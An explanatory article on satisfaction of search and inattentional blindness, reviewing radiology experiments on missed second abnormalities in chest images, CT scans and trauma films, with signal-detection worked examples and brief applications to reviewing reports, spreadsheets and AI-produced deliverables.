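# Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness as causes of missed errors

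## What it means to miss a second error

Satisfaction of search is the tendency of people who have found one target in an image or document to miss another that they would have found if it had been the only one. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attention is on another task. Most of the evidence on both in expert work comes from radiology, where doctors search complicated images and a miss can be fatal. The practical question, in hospitals and elsewhere, is whether finding one flaw in a scan, report or spreadsheet makes a reviewer less likely to find the next.

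Radiologists who find one abnormality on an image of the chest, abdomen or skeleton sometimes miss a second. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews some fifty years of research and cites an estimate that these misses make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error. Undergraduates with no medical training make the same error when they look for letters on a computer screen, so the cause is probably not specific to X-rays or the people who read them.

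### Two kinds of miss

*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a paper on reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), describes a clinical case of satisfaction of search. A 48-year-old woman had a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed a dense mass there with spiky edges, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later CT scan, which builds up a stack of X-ray slices through the body, showed a mass in the left breast that was also cancer. When doctors went back to the mammogram, they could see an asymmetry in the left breast that had been missed the first time. Looking for a second tumour was part of the job, because breast cancers quite often have more than one site, as anyone who reads mammograms knows.

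In another clinical example, 12 ophthalmologists had to look for a malignant melanoma and rule it out, and 11 of them missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the cases in which inattentional blindness may have played a part. Psychologists call the description that a searcher holds in mind a search template. These doctors' template described a tumour, and the effects of iron did not fit it.

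The two effects differ in what the searcher expects. In satisfaction of search, the searcher knows that there may be more targets and is supposed to find them. In inattentional blindness, the object is a surprise and has nothing to do with the task. Hults and colleagues count a study as a test of inattentional blindness only if the object is entirely unexpected, people can do their main task without noticing it, and the experimenter checks directly whether they saw it. Surgical staff who lose count of the swabs left in a patient while counting uses of an instrument do not qualify, because they know that swabs are there.

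The border is less clear in practice. Radiologists use the term "incidental finding" for a clinically important abnormality other than the one they took the scan to look for. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the example of a broken rib on a scan for lung cancer. The radiologist ought to report the rib, so finding it is broadly part of the job, but it may not be in the search template. Wolfe treats such a miss as closely related to both effects. He also cites his own team's study, in which only four of 24 radiologists reported a picture of a gorilla that the team had put into a lung scan. Someone who checks the formulas in a spreadsheet, with a vague instruction to flag anything else that looks odd, is in much the same position as the radiologist looking for lung cancer.

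Whether a miss is classed as satisfaction of search or inattentional blindness makes no difference to the patient whose tumour or rib was missed, but it matters for preventing the next miss. People who do badly on tests of vigilance, or sustained attention, also miss more second targets, so an employer might reduce these misses by selecting vigilant people. Hults and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of 38 articles on inattentional blindness, which found little sign that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. If that is right, employers can't use those tests to select people who are less prone to inattentional blindness. Experience may help when it leads people to half expect the object. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun lying in view on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers.

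Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness call for different remedies. Against satisfaction of search, *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends a structured survey of the whole image before the reader concentrates on the main finding. This survey can bring the reader back to places where a known type of target might be, but it helps much less with an object that nobody thought to include in the survey. For such objects, Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people with other expectations or another task, for whom the object would be relevant. For example, one reviewer might check a spreadsheet's formulas while a colleague checks whether the totals are plausible for a business of that size.

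### Where the two names come from

The idea of satisfaction of search goes back to two radiologists, W. J. Tuddenham, in a 1962 article on visual search and reader error, and M. J. Smith, in his 1967 book *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. They supposed that a radiologist who has found an abnormality feels satisfied that the image now has a meaning, and stops looking too early. Tuddenham therefore wanted radiologists to search systematically, for instance from left to right across the film, and to train with an automatic scanning device that would teach them to do so.

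About thirty years passed before anyone tested the explanation that readers stop searching too early. When researchers at the University of Iowa timed radiologists, they found that the readers spent as long on chest images with two abnormalities as on images with one, which is hard to reconcile with early stopping. Wolfe concludes that the original idea was incorrect as a general account. Cognitive psychologists prefer the term "subsequent search miss", which describes the event without implying a cause. Other proposed explanations include that the first find biases the searcher towards similar targets, or that it uses up attention. There is still some evidence for early stopping. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found that people did stop sooner once they had found an easy target, and that those who stopped soonest tended to have the largest drop in performance.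 The older name remains common in radiology, and it is safest to read it as a label for the effect rather than an explanation.

The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined "inattentional blindness" in the 1990s. They wanted to know how much people perceive without any attention at all. Earlier experimenters had played a different voice into each ear and told listeners to ignore one, but listeners might still have given that voice a little attention. Mack and Rock avoided this problem by showing people an object they did not expect. Their volunteers judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and after several rounds another object appeared along with the cross. Depending on the conditions, 25% to 75% of people did not see it.

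The best-known demonstration is a video that the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris used in 1999. Viewers count the passes made by a group in white shirts and ignore a group in black shirts who are also passing a ball. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walks through the scene, and about half of the viewers do not notice. People can therefore miss an object despite its salience, which is how easily it stands out from its surroundings. Whether they notice it also depends on what they are attending to. In later computer versions, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the reverse was true for people who tracked white shapes.

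An inattentional blindness experiment gets only one usable trial from each person, because a viewer who has seen the gorilla, or answered a question about it, no longer finds the next one unexpected. The result is the share of people who noticed. Satisfaction of search can be measured in much more detail, because the same reader can go through dozens of images with and without targets.

### Misses, false alarms and the readiness to report

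The hit rate is the share of real targets that a reader reports. It is a poor measure of skill on its own, because a reader who reports an abnormality on every film will score 100%. Measuring skill also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of target-free cases in which the reader reports a target.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 abnormal chest films and 100 normal ones. She reports 80 of the abnormal films and raises a false alarm on 20 of the normal ones. Some weeks later she reads a comparable set and reports 70 of the abnormal films, with 12 false alarms. The ten-point drop in her hit rate doesn't by itself show whether she has become worse at seeing abnormalities.

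Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, answers the question with a simple model. Every film arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Suspicion varies around a low average for normal films and around a higher average for abnormal ones, in both cases along a bell curve of the same width. The reader reports an abnormality whenever her suspicion passes a certain level, the decision threshold, which is how sure she must be before she speaks up. Her ability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It goes by the symbol d′ ("d prime"), and the formula is

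d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the first set, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.7. For the second, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.12) is −1.17, and d′ is again about 1.7. She could tell sick from healthy as well as before. What moved was the threshold, which had stood 0.84 standard deviations above the average normal film and now stood 1.17 above it.

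| Reading | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80% | 20% | about 1.7 | about 0.88 |
| Second set, stricter threshold | 70% | 12% | about 1.7 | about 0.88 |
| For contrast, a real loss of ability | 70% | 20% | about 1.4 | about 0.83 |

Radiology researchers usually report the ROC area, which rests on the same reasoning. They ask readers how confident they are in each answer. Counting only the most confident reports as positive gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and counting less confident reports too raises both rates. Plotting these pairs traces a curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under it measures how well the reader separates abnormal from normal cases whatever her threshold, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. An area of 0.88 means that a randomly chosen abnormal film will look more suspicious to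 her than a randomly chosen normal one 88% of the time. Both of her sets of readings lie on the same curve.

Researchers who study satisfaction of search distinguish the same two patterns. According to Adamo and colleagues, hits fall in a Type I error but false alarms don't change, as in the bottom row of the table. In a Type II error both fall, because the reader has become more reluctant to report anything. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) found the Type II pattern in 20 radiologists who read chest images with and without an extra abnormality. The extra abnormality did not change how accurately they judged the others, but it made them less willing to report them. Urging such readers to report more freely would increase false alarms as well as hits.

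Psychologists' first laboratory study of the effect recorded only hits, without confidence ratings. A drop in hits alone cannot show whether searchers saw less or needed to be more certain before reporting a target.

### The same image with and without an added target

The case of the woman with two tumours illustrates satisfaction of search but doesn't prove that it caused the miss. The asymmetry in her left breast may have been so faint that most radiologists would have missed it in an otherwise healthy patient. The doctors who spotted it afterwards knew from the CT scan where to look. To attribute the miss to the first tumour, we would need to know whether the same radiologist would have spotted the asymmetry if the right breast had been normal.

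Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, compared how well radiologists detected the same abnormality with and without a second one in the image. They took images with a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated nodule, a small round spot, added. The nodule never overlapped the real abnormality, which was identical in both versions. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers excluded responses about the nodule from the analysis. The radiologists' accuracy in detecting the real abnormality fell when the nodule was present, and since nothing else in the image had changed, the difference had to come from the nodule.

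The design measures the effect of having another target in the image, even if the reader finds the nodule second or not at all. But every theory of the effect concerns what happens after someone has found that other target, so psychologists have often counted only the trials in which the easy target was found first. This restriction can make a harmless easy target seem to cause misses. Suppose 100 images each contain an easy and a hard target, and a searcher finds the hard one 60% of the time when it is alone. Suppose also that she always finds the easy target and that it does not affect her search for the hard one. She still finds 60 hard targets, ten of them before the easy one. An experimenter who discards those ten images is left with 50 hard targets found in 90 images, or 56%. The rate drops by four points only because the discarded images were the ones in which the hard target was easiest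 to see.

Hollingworth and colleagues dealt with both difficulties. They hid faint, half-transparent faces in photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Sixty people without medical training found the hard face in 58.3% of scenes when it was alone and in 48.1% when the easy face was there too. The rate was 46.2% on trials where they found the easy face first or found only that face. After correction for the discarded trials, the expected rate if the easy face did no harm was 55.4%, leaving a loss of about nine points. Eighteen radiologists showed a larger drop on the uncorrected comparison, from 68.5% to 50.0%, but Hollingworth and colleagues treat this as a supplement to the main result because the group was so small.

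The same logic applies to material other than pictures. An experimenter could give one group of reviewers a spreadsheet with a wrong total, give another group the same spreadsheet with a glaring error added to the first sheet, and compare how many in each group report the wrong total. She would also need error-free spreadsheets to count false alarms.

The question now also arises in checking AI deliverables, which are finished pieces of professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets or slide decks, produced by AI systems. In blinded pairwise grading, a grader compares two pieces of work on the same task, without knowing who or what made them, and says which is better. Another method is to score each piece against a rubric, a written list of points. A pairwise verdict alone doesn't list the flaws the grader found. If the grader found one mistake in a report and overlooked a worse one, the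 verdict will look the same as that of a grader who found both and still preferred the same piece.

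## Chest radiographs with an added nodule

A chest radiograph shows the ribs, collarbones, heart, large blood vessels and top of the abdomen as well as the lungs, and a radiologist may find something wrong in any of them. Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues at the University of Iowa relied on this in a long series of experiments, starting with the 1990 comparison of the same images with and without a simulated lung nodule. The nodule was the added target, and the test target was the patient's actual abnormality, which the Iowa group calls the native abnormality. Adamo and colleagues explain that the group chose nodules because they are among the few abnormalities that researchers could simulate realistically in an X-ray.

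The native abnormalities had little in common with a nodule or with each other. The images that Berbaum and colleagues used in 2015 contained 33, including pneumonia, broken ribs, a gallstone, two collapsed lungs and, in four patients, a windpipe pushed aside by a mass in the neck. Some of these are emergencies, but others, such as an extra pair of ribs at the base of the neck, are usually harmless. A radiologist reading these images has no single kind of abnormality to look for, as is normal in a clinic.

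### The loss on film

In the 1990 experiment, Berbaum and colleagues estimated ROC curves for each reader with and without the nodule, and summarised each curve by the area under it and by a distance much like d′. Both measures were lower on average when the nodule was present (P = .025 for the area and .017 for the distance). A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the nodule had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below .05. The evidence was weaker when the team pooled all the readers' answers into one curve (P = .080 for the area and .047 for the distance).

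The first experiment is respectable evidence, but it would not settle the matter on its own. The group found the loss of accuracy again in later experiments on film in 1991 and 1998. Berbaum and colleagues (2000), in *Proper ROC analysis and joint ROC analysis of the satisfaction of search*, then examined whether the loss depended on the type of ROC curve. One of their alternatives took account of where the reader located the abnormality as well as whether she reported one. The loss appeared in this replication too.

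In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) had ten observers read the radiographs and recorded when they reported each finding. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the native abnormality after 25, and their false alarms came at 33 seconds. Observers who stopped after finding the nodule would have finished in well under half the usual time, but inspections took equally long for images with two lesions, one lesion or none. The nodule did not delay observers who found the native abnormality.

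So most readers kept searching after they found the nodule. But equal total viewing time doesn't show that they searched the rest of the film equally well. Looking at a nodule and deciding what to say about it takes time, and a reader who always spends about 46 seconds on a film has less time for the rest of it. Berbaum and colleagues related the effect partly to how readers decide when to stop. They also found that interrupting the search to record each discovery lowered accuracy, so the timed readings differed somewhat from ordinary ones.

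### Where the readers looked

A reader can miss an abnormality because she never looked at that part of the film, or because she looked and didn't recognise what was there. An eye tracker can separate these cases. It records where the eyes rest and for how long. The radiologist Harold Kundel and his colleagues used such recordings to sort misses into three classes, which Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, describes:

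- In a search error, the reader's eyes never rest on the abnormality.
- In a recognition error, they rest on it for less than 0.48 seconds, which Kundel's group took as the minimum needed to recognise it as abnormal.
- In a decision error, they rest on it for longer than that, and the reader still fails to recognise it or dismisses it as normal.

Early stopping should produce mainly search errors, since the reader leaves part of the film unseen. Samuel, Kundel and colleagues (1995) ran the first eye-tracking test of satisfaction of search. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, they recorded the eye movements of eight radiologists reading chest images that contained simulated nodules, native abnormalities or both.

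Reviews sometimes group this experiment with the Iowa ones, but the effect was the opposite. The radiologists were worse at detecting the nodules when a native abnormality was present than when the chest was otherwise normal (P < .005), while the nodules did not harm detection of the native abnormalities. Samuel and colleagues concluded that satisfaction of search matters for subtle abnormalities and not for obvious ones, because an obvious abnormality captures attention. The Iowa results fit this explanation, since readers there missed the native abnormality, which was less salient than the nodule according to Hollingworth and colleagues.

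In Samuel's experiment, the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. They gave missed nodules prolonged attention only in images without a native abnormality. In images with one, they looked at the nodule more briefly, and recognition errors rose by 20%, according to Adamo and colleagues.

Samuel's group also reported that radiologists spent less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, which seems to suggest early stopping. But the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the recorded times are weak evidence of when they would have chosen to stop. The limit was also only about two-thirds of the 46 seconds that readers typically took in Iowa. It is less of a problem for the finding about fixations, since a radiologist who looked at a nodule and missed it had reached it before time ran out.

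In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), the Iowa group of Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists to test whether an added nodule drew their gaze away from other abnormalities. Each radiologist read ten radiographs, nine of which contained a native abnormality, both with and without a nodule. Again, they found fewer native abnormalities when the nodule was there. The nodule did not seem to draw their gaze away from the abnormalities they missed, which they looked at for 7.80 seconds when it was present and 7.45 seconds when it was absent. In a second comparison, readers who missed an abnormality in an image with a nodule had looked at it for 9.4 seconds, about as long as readers took (9.5 seconds) before they correctly reported one in an image without a nodule.

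Both results are evidence against a failure to look as the cause, though they come from only ten radiographs. In the great majority of these misses on chest radiographs, the reader looks at the missed abnormality.

It is less clear whether the readers failed to recognise the abnormality or considered and rejected it. A gaze of seven or eight seconds is many times longer than Kundel's cut-off for a decision error. But the tracker measures time on a region of the film, and the reader may have been studying a rib or the edge of the heart in the same region. Adamo and colleagues also object to using one cut-off for everything, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had readers speak their search aloud, and fewer misses looked like deliberate rejections than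 gaze times had implied. The division between recognition and decision errors is therefore uncertain, but few of the misses on plain films are search errors.

### Scans with hundreds of slices

A radiograph is a single picture, but readers have to scroll through a CT scan slice by slice. Taylor shows a chest examination with 3,184 images. Such a scan gives a reader far more to search, and the reader can skim large parts of it without ever deciding to stop searching.

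Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012) moved the experiment to chest CT in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*. Eighteen residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) read 70 examinations with and without added nodules. Half of the examinations had native abnormalities, which were varied and subtle. In one of these, the abnormality was a widened aorta, visible on slices 67 to 99, and the nodule was on slices 121 to 127, so a reader would never see both at once. The team then replaced many of the examinations with ones whose abnormalities were more noticeable, and 14 other trainees read the new set.

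Readers missed more native abnormalities when the radiograph contained an added nodule. They also raised fewer false alarms, and the ROC area did not change, which means their decision thresholds had become stricter (the Type II pattern).

Hollingworth and colleagues report that readers in this study spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that held the nodule than on the same slices without it, and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. The total time did not differ significantly, so an experimenter who recorded only that would have concluded that the nodule had no effect on search. Total time could also have hidden such a shift with the 1991 radiographs, although the 1998 gaze measurements are evidence against this for the abnormalities that readers missed.

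Most of the readers in the CT study were trainees, and more experienced radiologists might spread their time differently. However, separate evidence suggests that search errors are common in CT. In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, a conference abstract on how radiologists move their eyes through chest CTs, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) found that misses often occur because the radiologist never fixated the lesion. They suggest that someone who pauses on a slice while scrolling may overestimate how thoroughly they have searched it.

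This contrast is useful for written work. A one-page summary with a glaring mistake at the top is like a radiograph, because the reviewer's eyes will probably pass over the whole page anyway. A 60-page report or a 20-sheet workbook is more like a CT scan. A reviewer who spends ten extra minutes on an error in the third sheet might spend ten fewer on the remaining 17 and still finish at her usual time. The Iowa group did not test this on documents, but the mechanism requires only a long search and limited time.

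### The 2015 repetition

Berbaum and colleagues returned to chest radiographs in 2015, after radiology departments had replaced film with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 computed radiographs, roughly half of which contained a native abnormality.

This time the nodule did not reduce accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues measured accuracy as the hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate, which averaged 32.9% without the nodule and 32.6% with it (P = .93). A large P value doesn't prove that the rates are equal, but the measured difference was only 0.3 percentage points. When the team left out false reports of nodules, readers did very slightly better with the nodule present. Inspection time didn't change either (P = .58).

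Readers were less willing to report the other abnormalities when the nodule was present (P < .001). At the most lenient threshold, which counts everything a reader mentioned, they reported 47% of the native abnormalities without the nodule and 40% with it. Their false alarms on images without a native abnormality also fell, from 17% to 12%. The table gives the midpoint between the strictest and most lenient thresholds for these readings and two other sets.

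| Readings | Hits without nodule | Hits with nodule | False alarms without nodule | False alarms with nodule | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | 52.0% | 45.4% | 18.5% | 15.0% | Lower with nodule |
| Computed radiographs, 2015 | 34.6% | 29.0% | 11.5% | 7.5% | No change |
| Tired readers, 2017 | 39% | 33% | 10% | 5% | Effect was a threshold shift |

We can check the 2015 row against the formula for d′. Without the nodule, z(0.346) is −0.40 and z(0.115) is −1.20, for a d′ of 0.80. With the nodule, z(0.290) is −0.55 and z(0.075) is −1.44, for a d′ of 0.89. The readers found fewer abnormalities with the nodule present because they had become stricter about what to report, not because they were worse at telling abnormal films from normal ones.

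The last row comes from *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), in which 20 radiologists read 64 chest images near or at the end of a working day to test whether tiredness would bring back the older kind of effect. Hits and false alarms fell together again, and the researchers concluded that fatigue probably adds to satisfaction of search without changing its nature. The reluctance also reappeared in a trial of spoken checklists, *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016). The Type II result on digital radiographs has therefore appeared in more than one experiment, although the experiments share a design and some researchers.

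### What the older data contained

After the 2015 result, Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the 1990 and 2000 film experiments with the newer methods. They confirmed the loss of accuracy (P < .01) and found a shift in thresholds that nobody had noticed at the time (P < .01).

The reanalysis shows both effects. The strictest threshold shows the Type I pattern: hits fell from 44.3% without the nodule to 38.9% with it, while false alarms were 4.3% and 5.3%, a difference well within chance. The most lenient threshold shows the Type II pattern, with hits falling from 59.7% to 51.9% and false alarms from 32.8% to 24.7%. Adamo and colleagues describe the errors in the early film studies as primarily Type I, but a mixture fits the numbers better. On this interpretation, film readers became both less able to tell abnormal from normal and more reluctant to report abnormalities, whereas readers in 2015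 only became more reluctant.

Berbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the reason the loss of accuracy disappeared is unknown. They point out that, in the meantime, digital images had replaced film, doctors were ordering far more CT and MRI scans, often as the first examination, and the training of radiologists had shifted accordingly. Because these changes happened over the same years, the experiments can't separate their effects.

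The two sets of experiments also used different images and different readers. Hit rates were much lower in 2015 than in the film studies (35% against 52% without a nodule), and false alarm rates were lower too. The native abnormalities may have been harder to see on the newer images, or radiologists who mostly read CT may have had less practice finding them on plain radiographs. Either could change the effect of an added nodule. A cleaner test would have today's radiologists read the old and new cases in the same session, with and without added nodules. If the nodules again reduced accuracy on the old cases, the difference between the studies would probably be due to the images.

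### What each type would mean for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer finds a wrong total on page 3 of a report that also misquotes a source on page 14. Under a Type I effect, finding the first mistake has made her worse at telling faulty passages from sound ones. A second reviewer who has not seen the wrong total, or who checks only the sources, would be a better remedy than asking her to flag more passages, because flagging more would not restore that ability.

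Under a Type II effect, the reviewer can still tell that the quotation on page 14 looks wrong, but she needs to be surer before mentioning it, perhaps because the doubt seems trivial next to the wrong total. The person who commissioned the review can still use her judgement by asking for a separate list of doubtful points, each with a confidence rating. Someone else can then decide which to follow up.

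A stricter threshold isn't always a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with a lung nodule also have another abnormality. If radiologists behaved as they did at the lenient end in 2015, the nodule would lead them to miss about seven more of those 100 abnormalities, but it would also spare about 52 of the other 900 patients a false alarm. Many doctors would accept that exchange for an extra pair of ribs, but not for a collapsed lung or for the second tumour in the woman whose mammogram showed a mass in only one breast. The experiments counted all native abnormalities alike, so the averages don't show whether readers held back mostly on the trivial ones.

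Reduced search can also produce the Type II pattern without any reluctance to report. If a reader normally reports 50% of abnormalities and gives false alarms on 20% of normal cases, skipping a fifth of each image after finding a nodule will cut both rates by about a fifth, to 40% and 16%. Her d′ falls only from 0.84 to 0.74, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a pure change of threshold. Berbaum and colleagues interpreted the stricter thresholds in the CT study as a sign of less searching, and the shorter time spent on the other slices supports this interpretation. In the 2015 radiograph study, they found no reduction in total time and concluded that the reluctance did not come from reduced search.

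The difference matters to anyone managing reviewers because a reviewer who read page 14 but said nothing about it can still answer a question about it. If she skimmed the page because she had spent her time on page 3, she has no doubts to report, and someone else will have to read it properly.

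## Injured patients with several fractures

In the chest experiments, both abnormalities were in the same examination. But someone hurt in a car crash usually has X-rays of several parts of the body, so a radiologist may find a broken wrist on one film and overlook a cracked ankle on another. Injuries also range from trivial to life-threatening, which allowed researchers to test whether a serious first finding causes more missed injuries than a minor one.

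Readers find fewer of the later abnormalities. Ashman, Yu and Wolfman (2000) reported in *Satisfaction of Search in Osteoradiology* that in bone cases with several findings, radiologists detected the first in about 78% of cases and the second and third in about 40%. This drop of almost half does not by itself show that the first finding caused readers to miss the later ones.

But these figures compare different abnormalities, not the same abnormality with and without other injuries. Suppose readers find a certain wrist fracture 78% of the time and a hairline crack in the heel 40% of the time when each is the only injury. If a patient has both, and neither affects the search for the other, the rates will still be 78% and 40%. Readers also tend to find the easiest abnormality first, so most easy ones will count as "first" and most hard ones as "second" or "third".

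Readers can find at least one abnormality much more often than they find at least two, even if all the abnormalities are equally hard to see and finding one doesn't interfere with finding another. A reader who has a 40% chance of finding each of three fractures, whatever else she finds, will find at least one in 78% of cases (1 − 0.6³) and at least two in only 35%. This isn't a full model of Ashman's result, because this reader would find all three in just 6% of cases.

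### The same fracture with and without another

The Iowa group had already made the matched comparison that Ashman's figures lack. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) created 65 imaginary trauma patients, each by combining radiographs from several real patients that looked as if they came from one person. In 46 of the imaginary patients, one radiograph showed a subtle fracture that served as the test target. Readers saw each patient in two versions, one with no fracture on the other radiographs and one in which the team had replaced a normal radiograph with one showing an additional fracture. The test target was the same in both versions, as it had been when Berbaum and colleagues added nodules to chest images.

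Readers were significantly less accurate on the test fractures when they reported the added fracture. The added fracture was on a different radiograph, so it could not have covered the test fracture or cluttered the image around it. The effect must have carried over from one image to another.

The result applies only to cases in which readers reported the added fracture. This selection probably doesn't explain the drop, because a reader who reports the added fracture is likely to be more alert on that case than one who misses it, which should also help her find the test fracture. A more serious limitation is that the readers worked from films of invented patients, most of whom had a subtle fracture. Radiologists in an emergency department see many patients with no fracture and may search differently.

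### Does a serious injury hide a minor one?

The Iowa researchers expected serious injuries to cause the most misses, and said that many radiologists expected the same. Berbaum (2001), in *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries*, reported evidence for this view. Ten radiologists read ten simulated trauma cases both with and without an added fracture on the first radiograph, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The added injuries were minor limb fractures, with the bone cracked but still in place, in one experiment and more clinically important injuries in another. Only the more important injuries reduced detection of the test fractures.

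Readers spent less time on the later radiographs when the first one showed a fracture. But Berbaum concluded from the gaze times that faulty scanning did not cause the misses. As with the chest radiographs, a reader could look at the abnormality and still fail to report it.

Six years later, the group found the reverse in *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007). The study used 70 simulated patients, each with images of three parts of the body. Any added fracture was in the first part, and the test fractures were in the second or third. Twelve radiology readers detected substantially fewer test fractures when a minor fracture had been added (P < .01). Added fractures of the neck and pelvis, which carry a high risk of lasting harm, did not have a similar effect on another 12 readers. The team repeated the experiment with 17 orthopaedic readers,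 who are more directly involved in treating such patients, and again found no effect from the serious injuries.

This comparison may have been flawed because the serious injuries were usually on CT scans but the test fractures were on radiographs, and a finding on one type of image might not affect how people read another. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, therefore showed 24 readers the serious injuries on radiographs too. The injuries needed immediate treatment, but they still did not reduce detection of the subtle fractures. The conference version of this work, *Satisfaction of search errors detecting subtle fractures*, concluded that the evidence as a whole "rejects the hypothesis" that severity determines the effect.

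Schartz, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma in CT*, then put a severe injury and a small fracture in the same scan. They paired 35 neck CTs showing severe injuries with 35 similar scans of uninjured necks, and used software to add the same small fracture to both scans in 16 of the pairs. Twenty radiologists read the scans over two sessions. They detected the small fractures less well when there was also a severe injury, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07).

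| Experiment | Readers | Simulated cases | Minor first injury | Serious first injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berbaum, 2001 | 10 | 10 | No effect found | Fewer test fractures detected |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2007 | 12 for minor injuries; 12 and 17 for serious ones | 70 | Fewer test fractures detected | No effect found, in two experiments |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2012 | 24 | 70 | Not tested | No effect found |
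| Schartz and colleagues, 2016 | 20 | 35 pairs of scans | Not tested | Poorer detection, not significant |

The 2001 result differs from the others and rests on only ten cases. The later experiments are good evidence that serious injuries aren't especially distracting, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. Schartz and colleagues reported that the drop in their experiment was no greater than the drop less severe injuries had caused in earlier work. But those less severe injuries had a clear effect in 2007, and an experiment with only 16 added fractures could easily miss an effect of similar size.

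The experiments also don't show that minor injuries reduce detection of other fractures more than serious ones do. In 2007, different people read the cases with minor and serious injuries, and a drop in detection can be significant in one group but not in the other even when the two drops don't reliably differ. To settle this, the same readers would have to look for the same test fractures after a minor injury, after a serious one and after none, and the researchers would have to compare the two drops directly.

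A serious injury might plausibly interfere less with the search for other fractures. Radiologists know that a blow strong enough to break a pelvis often breaks something else, so they could search more carefully when they see a broken pelvis. According to the trade publication Health Imaging, the median reading in the 2016 experiment took 42 seconds longer when the scan showed a major injury and 18 seconds longer when it contained a simulated fracture. But some of the 42 seconds must have been spent on the major injury itself, and the total doesn't show whether readers searched the rest of the neck more thoroughly.

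Hospitals shouldn't reserve second readings for patients in whom the first reader found a serious injury, because a reader who has found only a small crack in a finger may be just as likely to miss another fracture.

### How often it happens in hospitals

These experiments show that one fracture can cause a reader to miss another, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Anbari and West estimate that such misses make up as much as a third of certain reading errors. This is a share of errors, not of examinations, so if radiologists made an error of the relevant kind in 3% of examinations, such misses would affect up to 1% of examinations.

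Banaste, Caurier and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Body CT in Patients with Multiple Traumas*, reviewed 2,354 consecutive examinations from 26 hospitals, which on-call radiologists had read remotely at a teleradiology centre. The radiologists missed 8.8% of injuries, and the risk of a miss was higher in patients with more than two injured body parts, according to Health Imaging's *3 factors that lead to missed injuries in multi-trauma CT patients*. Banaste and colleagues suggested satisfaction of search as a possible explanation.

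Satisfaction of search may contribute to missed fractures in patients with several injuries, but these patients also give the radiologist more chances to miss one. If each injury independently has an 8.8% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss is 8.8% for a patient with one injury and about 37% for a patient with five. A review that counts patients with a missed injury will therefore find more of them among patients with several injuries, even if no injury makes another harder to detect.

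Badly hurt patients may also be unable to say where it hurts or to lie still, and their doctors are in a hurry. *Analysis of Missed Skeletal Injuries Detected Using Whole-Body Bone Scan* (2023) covers 1,658 trauma patients, of whom 146 had skeletal injuries that doctors initially missed. Of these 146, about a fifth had been in shock and about 75% scored 16 or more on the Injury Severity Score, a common cut-off for major trauma, compared with 46% of the other patients who scored that high. A team trying to stop a patient's bleeding may not look at a sore foot until days later, whatever the radiologist found on the scan.

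Auditors face the same problem when they attribute a missed second abnormality to satisfaction of search, because the record would usually look the same if the radiologist had missed it for an unrelated reason.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a subtle fracture, and that radiologists report another injury in 300 of them. If radiologists miss 10% of the subtle fractures whether or not they report another injury, they will miss 100, including 30 in patients with another reported injury. An auditor who attributes those 30 misses to satisfaction of search will conclude that it caused 30% of the errors, although it caused none.

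Now suppose that the other injury does interfere, and raises the miss rate in those 300 patients from 10% to 15%. Radiologists will miss 45 fractures in these patients and 70 in the others, or 115 in total. The auditor will attribute 45 misses, or 39%, to satisfaction of search. The other injury caused only 15 of them, or 13% of the total, and the records of those 15 patients may look exactly like the records of the other 30.

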